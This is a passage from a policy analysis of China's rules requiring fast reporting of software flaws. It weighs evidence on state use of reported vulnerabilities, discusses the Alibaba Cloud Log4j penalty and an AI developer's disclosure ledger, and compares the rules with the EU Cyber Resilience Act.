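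Benincasa's 2024 study for ETH Zurich reached a similar conclusion by following Chinese researchers through hacking contests and foreign bug bounties. In his War on the Rocks summary, *From World Champions to State Assets*, he argues that China relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find critical weaknesses in American systems. The study explains why the state would want these hackers' findings, but it can't show what happened to most of the individual flaws.

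The most concrete evidence is a leaked chat from the hacking contractor i-Soon about asking the Ministry of Public Security for unknown flaws that contestants had found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs, calling the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chat shows that a contractor expected the police to have the flaws, but it concerns a contest, not reports that companies filed under the Regulations. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) traces China's efforts to reshape the market in such flaws back to 2016, well before the two-day rule.

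American official sources are more certain. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress, may have had information it couldn't publish, but its mandate is to look for threats from China.

The Chinese government says the Regulations are meant to get flaws fixed and users warned, and it denies sponsoring hacking. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows departments to use information they obtain through cybersecurity work only for "safeguarding cybersecurity". That would rule out using a reported flaw to spy on a foreign company, unless an agency counted spying on foreign hackers as defence. When Atlantic Council researchers sent CNCERT questions, it referred them to its press releases.

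Defence is probably also a motive. Cary and Del Rosso accept that sharing reports early could help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a fix is ready, and the ministry has a team that helps app makers with repairs. The Strategist also considers opportunistic hacking possible but doesn't treat it as the only purpose. A government can use the same database for both defence and hacking, and the public evidence doesn't show how often China does either.

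None of this evidence concerns AI flaws. Intelligence officers would have little use for a jailbreak of Yuanbao, because its users are mostly in China and the Cybersecurity Law already obliges Tencent to help police and state security with investigations. Flaws in AI software that people run abroad, such as a coding assistant or an agent with access to someone's email, would be much more useful. The two-day reporting duty also applies most clearly to these products.

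### The Alibaba Cloud penalty

The best-known enforcement case involved Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of programs and maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in it and told the foundation. The ministry learned of the flaw from another source about two weeks later. In December it suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner of its threat-sharing platform for six months. Alibaba Cloud said it hadn't realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to improve.

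Under the text of the Regulations, the engineer acted properly, because Apache was the provider and it is legal to tell a foreign provider about its own flaw. Alibaba Cloud may have had a separate duty to report if, as is likely, products it supplied to customers contained Log4j. Otherwise, its obligation came from its partnership with the ministry. The ministry suspended that partnership but did not fine the company. Cary and Del Rosso mention the case in a footnote and suggest that companies seem to have to report flaws in other people's code as well. It is fairer to say that the ministry expects this of large companies, whether or not the text requires it.

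That expectation now matters to AI developers, who are finding many flaws in other people's software. Z.ai's disclosure ledger lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including Linux and FreeBSD. Of these, 1,097 are rated high or critical, and only 53 are public. Z.ai is allowed to report the flaws to each project's foreign maintainers, but to no other foreign party. After the Log4j case, it would be prudent to tell the ministry at the same time. Several public entries have CNNVD numbers, but CNNVD also lists flaws that others have already published, so the numbers don't prove that Z.ai reported those flaws early.

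### The European rule

European law also sets a short deadline. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The warning goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The main difference is that a white hat's report of a flaw nobody has exploited triggers a reporting deadline in China but not in Europe. The European duty covers only severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. European authorities therefore receive reports of fewer unrepaired flaws, and mostly ones that some attacker already knows about. Security experts still objected while the European law was under discussion, arguing that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and tempt governments to use them.

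The Act is clearer about hosted services. It counts remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. The servers behind a chatbot app would normally count, but a website-only chatbot generally would not. A similar sentence in the Chinese Regulations would settle most of the doubt about Yuanbao's servers. The status of jailbreaks would still be uncertain, because the European definition of a vulnerability also requires a weakness that someone can exploit in a cyberattack, and persuading a chatbot to write a banned play is not clearly a cyberattack.
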